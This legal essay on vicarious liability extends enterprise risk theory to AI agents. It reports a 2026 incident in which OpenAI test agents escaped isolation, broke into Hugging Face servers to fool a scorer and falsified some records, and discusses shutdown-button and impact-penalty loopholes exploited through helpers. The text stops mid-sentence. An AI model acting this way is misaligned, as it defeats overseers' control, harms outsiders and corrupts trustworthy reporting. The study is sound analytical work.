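The American Law Institute, the body of judges, lawyers and scholars that produces the Restatements, kept the motive test when it revised its summary of agency law in 2006. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee who follows his own course without meaning to serve the employer at all is outside the scope of employment. Geistfeld (2024) gives the Institute's reasons in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*. The Institute thought it "neither fair nor true-to-life" to treat someone pursuing only his own ends as his employer's representative. It also thought a foreseeability test would make results harder to predict and confuse courts, which already use "foreseeability" to mean something else in negligence cases.

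Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, finds that the motive test is still the majority rule by a wide margin and that attempts to replace it have largely failed. The Institute likewise reported in a 2023 draft of its Restatement of tort law that the great majority of American courts had not followed the "characteristic risk" approach.

The reason courts themselves give most often is fear of unlimited liability. Some plaintiffs have relied on an older Restatement provision that makes an employer liable when the employment relationship "aided" the employee in committing the tort. Courts in Michigan, New Jersey and Iowa refused to adopt it, and Michigan's highest court complained that the provision "essentially has no parameters". The American scholar Gary Schwartz made a similar objection to Friendly's reasoning. He argued that if an injury's being characteristic of an activity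 were reason enough for liability, employers should be liable even when no employee was careless. But the law doesn't make bus companies pay for all injuries to passengers, although such injuries are characteristic of running buses.

In *Burton v. Chen* (2023), a patient with chronic pain alleged that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her medication. She asked the Supreme Court of Utah to adopt the wider test, but it kept its existing rule. The court said that anyone seeking to overturn established law carries a heavy burden, and that she had offered little beyond the claim that the old rule was unfair. According to LexPlug's *Kuehn v. White*, a court in Washington State rejected California's theory because so large a change in social policy belonged to the legislature.

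The argument that the motive test is predictable is only partly convincing. The test gives a clear answer in most sexual assault cases, since the victim nearly always loses, but it is much less clear about ordinary errands. Geistfeld cites a guard at a Utah steel plant who hit someone while driving to a café on a short break. The state's highest court thought a jury could find that she was serving her employer, because guards have to eat and she had chosen a quick way to do it. The Texas Supreme Court ruled the other way on an oilfield worker who had gone for food and water, observing that nearly every task that meets a worker's personal needs also benefits the employer indirectly.

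Deference to the legislature is also questionable, because judges invented both the motive test and vicarious liability, and it is hard to argue that they lack the power to revise them. But a legislature can give employers notice, cap awards and require insurance, whereas a court that changes the rule usually applies the new one to employers who had no reason to expect it.

Some courts accept the theory's reasoning without adopting its test. In *Wayman v. Accor North American, Inc.*, a Kansas court noted that the state's highest court regards placing losses on the enterprise as the modern justification for vicarious liability. The *Wayman* court still refused to make a business pay for every injury caused by an employee whom it required to live on its property. For the business to be liable, the employee must have been doing the job or something reasonably incidental to it.

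### Geistfeld's proposal

Geistfeld thinks the wider test has fared badly partly because its supporters borrowed it from workers' compensation and defended it with a contested theory of strict liability. He would derive much the same test from rules that judges already apply in ordinary tort cases.

He begins with the idea behind the motive test, that an employee acting for his employer becomes, in law, the employer's other self. But tort law treats them as two separate people, since an employee who commits a tort on orders is personally liable for it. The law therefore needs a rule for how far one is liable for the other's acts.

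Tort law generally limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct tortious. This rule applies to strict liability as well as negligence. For example, the owner of a dog known to chase bicycles dangerously is strictly liable if it knocks down a cyclist, but not if it uncharacteristically bites someone standing on a lawn. Geistfeld treats setting up and controlling an employment relationship as the employer's conduct, and the misconduct this foreseeably makes more likely as the relevant risk. Under this approach, the employer is liable when employees trying to serve it are careless or overzealous, as some inevitably will be, and the motive test gives the same result. The employer is also liable for a wrong done for purely personal reasons if the job raised the risk of that wrong above its background level.

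The injury must then come from that raised risk. Geistfeld illustrates this with an 1899 case in which a tree fell on a speeding railcar. The car would not have been under the tree at a lower speed, but speeding did not make the tree more likely to fall. Similarly, an assault that merely happens at work does not come from a risk the job raised. In *Burton*, the assistant allegedly used his control over the patient's medication to get what he wanted, so Geistfeld thinks the job arguably did raise the risk.

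He finds the reasoning in *Lisa M.* untenable, because a hospital can easily foresee that a technician alone with a trusting patient might deceive her. If judges want to spare hospitals from liability, he thinks they should say openly that strict liability could make medical care more expensive or harder to get, as California's courts have done for makers of prescription drugs.

The proposal would let a judge widen liability without endorsing a theory of enterprise, but extending the rule from dogs to employers is harder to justify than it looks. The rule about risks limits a strict liability that the law already imposes. It does not explain why a careful employer should be strictly liable, and foreseeable risk ordinarily creates only a duty of reasonable care. Geistfeld's test also has to compare the job's risk with a background level, so it raises the same dispute about baselines. He accepts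 that this comparison will sometimes be hard and replies that negligence courts already make such comparisons. They do, but negligence courts impose liability only for carelessness, whereas a mistaken comparison under his test could make a careful employer liable.

### Outside North America

A 2003 case note, *Vicarious Liability in England and Australia*, said the Canadian decisions were still having an impact "across the common law world". It took them to mean that an employer is liable if and only if the work created or increased the risk of that kind of tort. Few courts outside Canada adopted that rule.

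In England, the House of Lords held a school's owners liable for a warden's abuse of boys in a boarding house in *Lister v. Hesley Hall* (2001). Geistfeld says the decision took the same basic approach as *Bazley*, but the judges were more guarded. Lord Steyn praised the Canadian judgments, then asked only whether the abuse was so closely connected with the warden's employment that it would be fair and just to hold the owners liable. Lord Hobhouse objected that giving the policy reasons for a rule is different from stating the rule. In 2012 the Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords, said in a case about a Catholic teaching order that creating a risk of abuse was always likely to be important but was not enough by itself.

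English judges have since given risk a smaller role. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who published its payroll data online out of spite, although he had been given the data for his job. *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v. BXB* (2023) concerned an elder who raped a member of his congregation at his home after they had been out evangelising together. Lord Burrows held that the elder had abused a friendship and was not acting as an elder. He told judges to apply the close connection test first. In difficult cases they could then check the result against the idea that an organisation should bear the risk of activities from which it benefits.

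The High Court of Australia has been more sceptical of the test. In *Hollis v. Vabu* (2001), it held a courier firm liable for a bicycle courier who had knocked down a pedestrian, but it cited *Bazley* to help decide whether the courier was an employee. In *Prince Alfred College v. ADC* (2016), about abuse by a boarding school housemaster, it asked whether his assigned role had given him the occasion for the abuse. It told judges to consider authority, power, trust, control and the ability to achieve intimacy. These resemble the factors in *Bazley*, but Australian judges use them to examine the employee's role, not to ask whether the enterprise raised the risk. In *CCIG Investments v. Schokman* (2023), an island resort had housed two employees in one room, and one came back drunk and urinated on the other, who was asleep, which brought on a medical attack. The court held that the employer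 was not liable because the act had no real connection with the man's work. Friendly, by contrast, had held the government liable in the case of a drunken sailor returning to quarters it had insisted on. In *Bird v. DP* (2024), about a priest who abused a small boy on pastoral visits to his family, the High Court refused to extend vicarious liability beyond employees, partly because a wider category would be uncertain. A Canadian court could have held the diocese liable, as one did in *Bennett*.

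Singapore's Court of Appeal reasons more like Canada's courts, although it too asks whether there was a close connection. In *Skandinaviska Enskilda Banken v. Asia Pacific Breweries* (2011), a brewery's finance manager forged company documents to borrow enormous sums from foreign banks, and gambled the money away. The court drew on the aims of compensation and deterrence in *Bazley* but decided for the brewery, because the banks had lent without proper checks and were better placed to stop the fraud. Friendly made a similar point about the drydock's missing locks, but it affected the result only in Singapore. In *Ng Huat Seng v. Munib Mohammad Madni* (2017), the same court recognised enterprise risk as a justification for vicarious liability and used it to explain why a homeowner was not liable for an independent demolition contractor, who ran his own business.

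South African judges were linking employers' liability to risk by 1945, when the chief justice reasoned in *Feldman v. Mall* that someone who works through a servant creates a risk that the servant will prove careless or untrustworthy. The courts' test, however, asks whether the employee was acting purely for himself and, if so, whether his act was still closely enough linked to the employer's business. In *K v. Minister of Safety and Security* (2005), three uniformed policemen on duty offered a stranded woman a lift and raped her. The Constitutional Court held the minister liable because the men had a duty to protect her and she had trusted them as police officers. In 2011 it extended this liability to a case involving an officer on standby who was driving a police car. The Supreme Court of Appeal gave risk an explicit role in *Stallion Security v. Van Staden* (2019). A security firm's employee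 had robbed and murdered a man in an office building the firm guarded, which his job had given him the means to enter and leave. The court held the firm liable and said that an employer's creation of a risk may help to establish the close link. McLachlin, by contrast, had thought that the employer of a guard who burned a building down for fun should not have to pay.

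## Would the theory make a company liable for what its AI agents do?

In all the cases so far, a human committed the wrong. Companies now also give tasks to AI agents, AI systems that work through many steps and use software tools without a person approving each step. An AI agent can cause many of the same losses as an employee, for example by sending a customer's savings to the wrong account. But it is not a legal person, so it owes nobody a duty and cannot commit a tort.

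An employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong that a worker has committed. In law, an AI agent is more like a van's burst tyre than its careless driver, so the company is not vicariously liable for harm the agent causes. The injured person can sue the company for its own carelessness, or the software's maker for a defect, but may be unable to prove either.

Suppose that the delivery company replaces its drivers with self-driving software. The drivers' lapses injured five people a year at £200,000 each, so the company paid £1,000,000. If the software injures eight people and nobody can prove carelessness or a defect, the company pays nothing and the victims bear

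8 × £200,000 = £1,600,000 a year.

The company saves £1,000,000 by switching to the more dangerous method. A court might call that choice careless if the victims could obtain the figures. But even if the software injured only two people a year, those two would not receive the compensation that a human driver's victims receive.

### Servants and tigers

In a comment to its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute wrote that a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and that programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, replies that technology has since advanced and that the Institute should amend the comment. She compares AI systems with products, animals, slaves, children and legal persons, and concludes that the best comparison is with an agent working for a principal.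 People create AI systems to carry out tasks, often in place of human agents. An AI system also owns nothing, so it can never pay a judgment itself, not even the 50 that Sykes's driver could pay.

Her reply does not remove the obstacle. Today's AI agents are far more capable than the software of 2006, but capability does not give a program legal duties, and a program without duties cannot commit a wrong. The comparison with animals, which Lior rejects, avoids this difficulty, because the keeper of a tiger is liable when it mauls someone even though the tiger has committed no tort. Lior objects that animals have needs and purposes of their own, whereas people make AI systems for human ends. That may be a good reason to call an AI system a servant, but it does not explain why liability should depend on the servant committing a wrong.

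O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents and training them to obey a broad range of existing laws. An agent that broke one of those duties would have acted unlawfully, which would supply the wrong for which a court could hold the company responsible. The proposal would require a large change in the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge.

### Employed algorithms

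A less drastic approach depends on how a company uses an AI system. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) treats an algorithm as "employed" if a corporation substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. Diamantis argues that the corporation should then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as if the algorithm were a human employee. To find the missing wrong, a court could ask whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort.

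Treating the algorithm as an employee also brings in the rules on scope of employment. In most American states, a court would have to ask whether the algorithm intended to serve the company. The company would be liable for everything the algorithm did if the court decided that a program can only intend to serve its user, and for none of it if the court decided that a program has no intentions.

Under enterprise risk theory, a court need not decide whether an AI agent has intentions. Judge Friendly thought an employee's motive had little to do with whether an accident was characteristic of the business, and Justice McLachlin held the Children's Foundation liable for acts that defeated its aims. A court following either judge would ask whether the agent's task, and the access that came with it, made the harm more likely. It could answer by looking at how such systems behave.

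The theory still needs intention for some torts. Careless driving is a tort whatever the driver was thinking, but deceit generally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. For torts like deceit, a court needs a rule for when to treat a machine's conduct as intentional. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose deciding this from a set of factors, separately for each legal purpose, without making AI systems legal persons.

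In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis later set out criteria for any scheme of vicarious liability for AI, including good outcomes and a realistic prospect of adoption, and concluded that most available models fail them.

### Three kinds of machine risk

Beckers and Teubner propose three liability rules for AI systems instead of a single rule for all. They set them out in their 2021 book, *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence*, and restated them in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023).

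Their first rule covers a task delegated to one algorithm. They apply it to a claim by a Hong Kong investor, Samathur Li Ki-kan, who lost over $20 million in one day in 2018 while a computer system was trading for him. If the broker who offered the system met his own duties, they argue, Li could recover nothing under present law. Under their rule, the broker would be liable if the algorithm's decision breached a duty of care or a contract. Courts would grant the algorithm a limited legal capacity, enough to breach the duties of the person using it.

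The second rule covers cases where people and algorithms work so closely together that nobody can tell which of them made the mistake. The producer, the programmers and the users would share the loss according to their control and economic benefit. Beckers and Teubner call this "enterprise liability", but it divides a loss within a network and has little to do with characteristic risk. The third rule covers harm from many interacting algorithms, as in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A fund paid for by the industry would compensate victims.

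Under the first rule, only the person or company that delegates the task is liable, because it chose to take the risk of delegating, though the manufacturer is still liable for defects under product liability law. This division resembles Keating's distinction between the steak knife and the soft car frame, but it is harder to apply to AI. A company that rents an agent decides the agent's tasks and access, while the developer decides how it is trained. If the agent forges a document to finish a task, the harm seems characteristic of both businesses.

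The third rule is the least convincing in terms of enterprise risk. A fund charges companies for harm caused by their competitors' systems, so each company has less reason to make its own safer. Beckers and Teubner reduce this problem by letting the regulator order companies to change their systems. A fund makes sense when the algorithms belong to many owners and no single algorithm caused the crash. It isn't needed when one company runs them all, because that company can be held liable without anyone knowing which algorithm did the damage.

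### The substitution argument

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, take the view that present AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. They argue that the law should either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people behind it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. They see no reason to give programs the benefit of a test of actual intent, because the law uses such tests mainly to protect human liberty, for instance so that people don't become afraid to speak, and a program has no liberty to protect.

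Their main example is a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They would treat the model as a product whose design may be defective, and hold its designers liable if they were negligent. This is fault liability, so a careful designer would owe no damages.

But Ayres and Balkin also say that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. This principle supports a stricter rule than the one they apply to the language model. If the delivery company owes only reasonable care after replacing its drivers with software, the switch has reduced its liability. To prevent this, a court would have to make the company pay whenever the software drives in a way that would be careless in a human driver. The company would still not be liable for an accident caused by a burst tyre.

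### What legislators and tribunals have done

California and the European Union have each closed part of the gap. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest causation or foreseeability, and the plaintiff must still establish a ground of liability, so the statute does not itself make a careful company liable.

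The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable without fault if the product is defective and injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It comes closer to enterprise liability, but it requires a defect, mainly targets manufacturers, and gives companies no claim for their own losses.

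A small Canadian case shows how a company might try the defence that California abolished. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal read the airline's defence as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It therefore did not have to decide whether an airline that had taken reasonable care would also be liable.

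The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024 and appointed Geistfeld, who proposed the risk-based version of vicarious liability, to lead the drafting. The project's principles will be recommendations that courts can ignore. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that current agency law lacks adequate tools for AI agents, and that lawyers should adapt it instead of abandoning it.

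### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse such work and had switched off safeguards it uses in its public products.

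The agents were supposed to work alone and without open internet access, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for ways to cheat and eventually entered dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

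Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that the agents were after the test's solutions.

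Neither *Bushey* nor *Bazley* was about software. The argument below is based on published facts rather than a lawsuit, and it treats OpenAI as the employer and the agents as its employees. A human tester who did what the agents did would almost certainly have committed a tort.

The motive test gives no clear answer. The agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test but also to deceive its scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, which is more evidence than anyone had about Lane, the sailor who turned the valves in *Bushey*. But they found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified records of what the agents had done.

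### Was it characteristic of the test?

The test in *Bushey* is whether a harm is characteristic of the activity, and intrusion into outsiders' systems seems characteristic of telling AI agents to break into software with their usual restraints lowered. Friendly would not have required OpenAI to foresee the route the agents took, just as he did not require the Coast Guard to foresee that Lane would turn the valves.

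OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face is like the bar in Friendly's example, which would have faced drunken customers no matter who employed them. Any company on the internet faces hackers, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. But Lane would probably have gone drinking in some port even if he hadn't been in the Coast Guard, whereas these agents were running only because OpenAI had started the test. The agents also had no private lives, so the exception for the sailor who shoots his wife's lover cannot apply.

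Without the test, these agents would have harmed nobody, so if the baseline is not running the test, everything they did counts as an increase in risk. Liability then has to be limited by the kind of harm. If an agent had published a false accusation against a scientist during the same test, OpenAI would have caused that harm too, but it would have had much less to do with breaking into software.

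After the intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT. If the rate fell exactly a hundredfold, the share of cases due to the missing protections would be

(100 − 1) / 100 = 99%.

Neither Friendly nor McLachlin had a figure like this. But the figure compares the test with a safer version of it. That comparison helps decide whether OpenAI was careless, whereas enterprise risk theory compares running the test with not running it.

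### Was there a strong connection?

*Bazley*'s five factors give a more mixed result. OpenAI gave the agents no authority over Hugging Face, which was not vulnerable as a child in a residential home is. OpenAI had also tried to deny the agents the opportunity to do this kind of harm. Two other factors favour liability. The work was adversarial and the agents rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible, so the work itself created pressure to use improper methods. Breaking into other people's systems was also an extreme form of what OpenAI had asked the agents to do, much as racing a rival bus was an extreme form of the driver's job in *Limpus*.

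McLachlin wrote the factors to help judges assess the connection, not to be counted. Here the connection with the assigned task is very close. Justice Binnie, who wrote for the majority in *Jacobi*, might still have objected that several unauthorised steps separated the test from the intrusion. That argument is weaker because, as OpenAI acknowledges, an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission.

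Hugging Face may not need vicarious liability if it can show that OpenAI was itself careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. Hugging Face could compare this to a delivery company keeping a driver on after learning of his convictions. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some signals should have led to an earlier response, but that is not an admission of negligence.

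The theory would matter more if OpenAI had used every reasonable safeguard and the agents had still escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Under a negligence rule, Hugging Face would then bear its own loss, though it had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. The shipyard in *Bushey*, by contrast, had agreed to take in the Coast Guard's crew and was paid for its work.

Making OpenAI pay might also prevent some intrusions. Kolt (2026) warns that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. A company cannot threaten an AI agent with dismissal as it can a driver, but it can retrain, restrict or stop the agent. OpenAI also found that monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. A company that had to pay for escapes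 regardless of fault would have a reason to run such monitoring during its tests and to consider whether a particular test was worth the risk.

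## Which results of a helper's work should an AI's goal count?

Companies give work to AI agents, which can pass it on by starting a second program, copying themselves, or handing the job to another company's agent. An agent's designers have given it a goal, meaning a standard for ranking the results of its possible actions. The goal may include limits, such as not reading private files. The designers have to decide when something a helper does should count as if the AI had done it. This question is much like the one in *Bushey* and *Bazley*.

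If the goal covers only what the AI does itself, an AI that must not read private files can start a helper without that limit and ask it for a summary of them. The AI then learns what the files contain without breaking its own limit.

### Machinery that won't stop

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) came across this loophole in *Corrigibility*, while working on how to switch an AI off. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. They looked for but did not find a goal under which an AI would shut down when someone pressed a button, would not try to prevent or cause the press, and would create helpers and successors only if those obeyed the button too.

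The simplest goal in "Corrigibility" gives the AI a high score for shutting down after its shutdown button is pressed. This score depends only on the AI's own final action, so a helper that keeps running doesn't lower it. The paper then lets the score also depend on the AI's earlier actions, including creating helpers that ignore the button. But an AI that expects a lower score after a press has a reason to prevent it, and one that expects a higher score has a reason to cause it. To remove both reasons, the paper adapts a method from co-author Stuart Armstrong, which adjusts the score after a press so that the AI's expected score is the same as it would have been without one.

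This payment cancels the penalty for disobedient helpers. In their example, an AI runs a construction project and writes the software that controls the heavy machinery. Let the project be worth 10 if the software ignores the button, and 9.99 if it obeys, because a stop command takes a little longer to write. Suppose that after a press, machinery that keeps going scores −1,000 and machinery that halts scores 0. The payment equals the project's value minus the shutdown score, so after a press the AI's total is

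−1,000 + (10 − (−1,000)) = 10

if it left out the stop command, and

0 + (9.99 − 0) = 9.99

if it wrote one. The totals are the same if nobody presses the button. The AI therefore leaves out the stop command, and Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however little it saved and however large the penalty. Including helpers in the goal achieves nothing if another part of the goal refunds whatever they cost.

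Impact penalties, which lower an AI's score when it changes the world, or its own power over the world, too much, have a related weakness. Armstrong's 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains how a subagent, a helper that the AI creates, can undermine them. If the penalty measures only the AI's own power, the AI can stay weak and build a strong helper. The post's *Appendix* on how such a helper could become powerful describes one that stands ready to alter the AI's prospects whenever the AI asks. The penalty stays very low because the AI could ask, even though it never does.

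AI agents already pass work to one another. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe chains in which a person instructs one agent, which hands part of the job to a second, which hands part of that to a third. They doubt that the person could reasonably audit the last helper in the chain.

### Charging for everything

Designers could close the loophole by making the goal count everything that goes wrong while a helper is working. Suppose that an AI can give a helper a job worth 0.8, to run on a rented server. The server has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing that day and destroying data worth 1,000, whether or not the helper uses it. The expected loss is

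0.001 × 1,000 = 1,

so a goal that charges the AI for the failure turns a gain of 0.8 into a loss of 0.2. The AI will never delegate the job, although delegating it does no harm.

Alternatively, the AI could make the failure less likely by taking control of the server and keeping its usual operators away from it. Justice McLachlin objected that it was unfair to make an employer an involuntary insurer. With an AI, the main worry is what it would do to avoid having the failure counted against it. An employer can buy insurance and carry on, but an AI can only delegate less or control more, and designers have good reason to fear an AI that gains by controlling other people's machines.

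Soares and colleagues saw a milder form of this danger. They considered requiring an AI to pass on its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", but rejected the idea because the AI might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Borrowing the test from tort law

Both errors have counterparts in employers' liability, so the law's way between them may be useful to AI designers.

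*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of using law to design AI systems. One is to use legal concepts as a blueprint, such as the rules of agency law on when an agent may pass its duties to a sub-agent and when it must ask for clarification. The paper treats who should pay for harm as a separate question. Vicarious liability is a rule about who should pay, but designers can use its limit on which harms count without adopting the rule on payment. The criterion below does this by adapting the material increase test from *Bazley*. It is not an established proposal in AI research.

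An outcome of a given kind counts if

P(outcome, given this task and this access) − P(outcome, given the baseline) ≥ t.

Here P is a probability and t is a threshold. In the baseline, the AI leaves the work undone. An outcome that counts enters the AI's goal as if the AI had produced it. The designers should choose the kinds of outcome, the baseline and the threshold in advance, because these choices strongly affect which outcomes count. The helper's motive is irrelevant, as Curry's was in *Bazley*.

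Suppose that an AI asks a helper to correct customers' addresses in a company's database, and gives it an administrator's credentials, which open every system the company has. Without the job, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody will get into the company's systems without authority that week. With it, the chance is 4 per cent. The helper might look through payroll records to find a missing address, or an outsider might trick it into using its credentials on his behalf. The chance of a hardware fault is 0.1 per cent with or without the job. If the threshold is 1 percentage point, the results are:

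- unauthorised access: 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 points, so it counts
- hardware fault: 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 points, so it does not count

The criterion can change what the AI does. Let the job be worth 20 with the administrator's credentials and 18 with credentials that open only the address table, because the helper then works more slowly. Let unauthorised access cost 1,000, and let the narrow credentials raise its chance to only 0.3 per cent. If the goal ignores helpers, the AI hands over the administrator's credentials, because 20 is more than 18. Under the criterion, those credentials are worth

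20 − 0.039 × 1,000 = −19,

while the narrow ones add 0.2 points, which is below the threshold, and are still worth 18. The AI chooses the narrow ones.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend the same practice as a security rule. An agent that delegates part of its job should grant only the permissions that part needs, which can be as narrow as read-only access to particular rows of a table. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets out a formal scheme for limiting access this way along chains of delegation. The criterion would give an AI a reason to hand over less access, in addition to the limits such systems impose.

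The AI gains by supervising its helper, since that reduces the 3.9 points, but not by guarding the server against faults. Those faults add nothing to its charge, and the criterion doesn't reward reducing a risk below the baseline.

A different baseline comes from a proposal about when an AI has behaved unreasonably. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a suggestion that it has done so if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of thing. This baseline would move as AI systems took over the work. Suppose that people given these credentials cause unauthorised access 1 per cent of the time and AI helpers 4 per cent, and that AI helpers do nine-tenths of such jobs. The combined rate is

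0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 per cent,

so the AI helpers exceed it by only 0.3 points, and on a 1-point threshold nothing they do would count. That comparison is also closer to a test of carelessness than to enterprise risk theory.

### Forty small jobs

The threshold leaves a gap. Let the AI split its work into forty jobs, each of which adds 0.1 points to the chance of unauthorised access. None of them reaches 1 point, but the chance that at least one leads to unauthorised access is

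1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9 per cent,

which is about what the administrator's credentials added in a single job.

The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the total, just as Tomašev and colleagues want organisations to check the combined effect of many separate permissions. But someone then has to decide which jobs to add together. If the total covers the AI's whole working life, a thousand nearly harmless jobs that add 0.01 points each come to about 9.5 points, and the AI is again penalised for ordinary work.

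A better repair is to drop the idea that an outcome either counts or does not. Courts need a threshold because, as Sykes conceded, they may be unable to work out the job's share of the harm. An AI's goal can charge for exactly that share. At a cost of 1,000 for unauthorised access, each of the forty jobs costs the AI

0.001 × 1,000 = 1,

and together they cost 40, against 39 for the single job with broad credentials. Splitting the work saves nothing. A proportional charge also deals with rare disasters. A job that adds half a point to the chance of destroying every patient record in a hospital is under the threshold, but few designers would want the AI to ignore it.

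Small probabilities are hard to estimate, though. Nearly every job slightly changes the chance of nearly everything, so a goal that penalized all these changes would depend mostly on guesses. Designers could limit the penalty to a short list of serious outcomes. They could also set a risk threshold for the whole project and require the AI to ask a person before exceeding it.

Even a proportional charge can miss a risk when a task is split among helpers. Suppose that one helper lists a hospital's computers, another writes a program that tries common passwords, and a third runs whatever program it finds in a folder. Doing only one or two of these jobs leaves the chance of a break-in unchanged, but doing all three raises it by 60 percentage points. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about screening, that a harmful purpose may appear only when somebody puts the results together. An AI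 that planned all three jobs can judge the plan as a whole, but if a person gives them to three unconnected AI systems, none of the systems can see the risk, and the criterion does not help.

A vague description of a job can also hide a risk. "Tidy the accounts folder" might or might not include deleting the only copy of last year's invoices. As with the teacher who shared a pupil's bedroom, it is safer to describe the helper's access than its job. Here, that means describing its permission to delete files.

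### Helpers of helpers

When a helper can delegate in turn, the AI should estimate the risk over everything that may follow from its own hand-off. Suppose that the first helper might pass the administrator's credentials to a second, who would add 4 points to the chance of unauthorised access. If the first helper's goal includes the same criterion, it might pass them on once in a hundred times, which adds

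0.01 × 4 = 0.04 points.

If its goal ignores helpers, it might do so half the time, which adds 2 points. The AI therefore has a reason to choose a helper that shares its limits. This improves on the construction project, where the AI would not give up anything to make the machinery obey. The incentive works only if no other part of the goal cancels the penalty.

The effect weakens with each hand-off. If the credentials must pass through three hand-offs, each with a 50% chance of happening, the chance of reaching the last helper is one in eight and its 4 points shrink to 0.5. Justice Binnie reasoned similarly in *Jacobi*, relying on the number of steps between the club's programme and the assaults. The calculation is correct if the estimates are, but they become less reliable at every step, and an AI that treats an unknown risk as a small one will favour long chains.

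Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person at the top for fresh authority. An AI could apply the same idea by treating an unlimited right to delegate as above the risk threshold, however low it estimates the risk to be. Their other safeguard passes claims down the chain of contracts, so if the last helper causes a loss, the first agent claims from its own helper, which claims from the next. This works for financial losses, but it doesn't help an AI whose goal is to keep files private, because compensation from a distant helper that leaked them doesn't make them private again.

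The hardest case is a successor with an unlimited task. Suppose that an AI creates a new version of itself, gives it all its access and tells it to do whatever is useful. If the baseline is that the old version carries on with the work, and each successor is 0.9 points more likely than the one before to enter systems without authority, every increase falls below the 1-point threshold. After ten replacements the risk has grown by 9 points, but none of that growth has counted. If the baseline is that nobody does the work, the criterion counts almost everything the successor does, including risks that the old version also took.

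The second baseline is preferable, although under it the criterion no longer separates characteristic risks from coincidences. A successor whose task covers everything it does has hardly any private life from which a coincidence could arise, so treating its acts as the AI's own seems right. The drawback is that the AI will have a strong reason not to create successors, but designers who want one could build it themselves.

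The criterion also requires a moment of delegation at which to compare the risk with a baseline. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an AI that must avoid starting intelligent subsystems in the course of its own reasoning, or else keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals. The AI gives such a subsystem no task or credentials, so there is no such moment.

### Judging one's own plans

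A court decides after the harm has happened, and the judge is not the employer. An AI would apply the criterion to its own plans in advance, which may prevent the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar case for designing AI agents to obey the law, especially in government work, where immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits. But an AI that judges its own plans can also look for plans that the criterion fails to catch.

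Soares and colleagues object to penalizing an AI for deception because an AI whose goal conflicts with its programmers' wishes still gains by misleading them. The penalty gives it a reason to search for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues think it is already a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if its programmers expect the search to fail. Today's systems do search for gaps like these, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face intrusion.

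An AI can defeat the criterion without any plan to do so. Suppose that it considers 100 ways of delegating a job, that each really adds 4 points to the risk, and that its estimates are good enough to put any one of them below the 1-point threshold only 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous plan looks safe is
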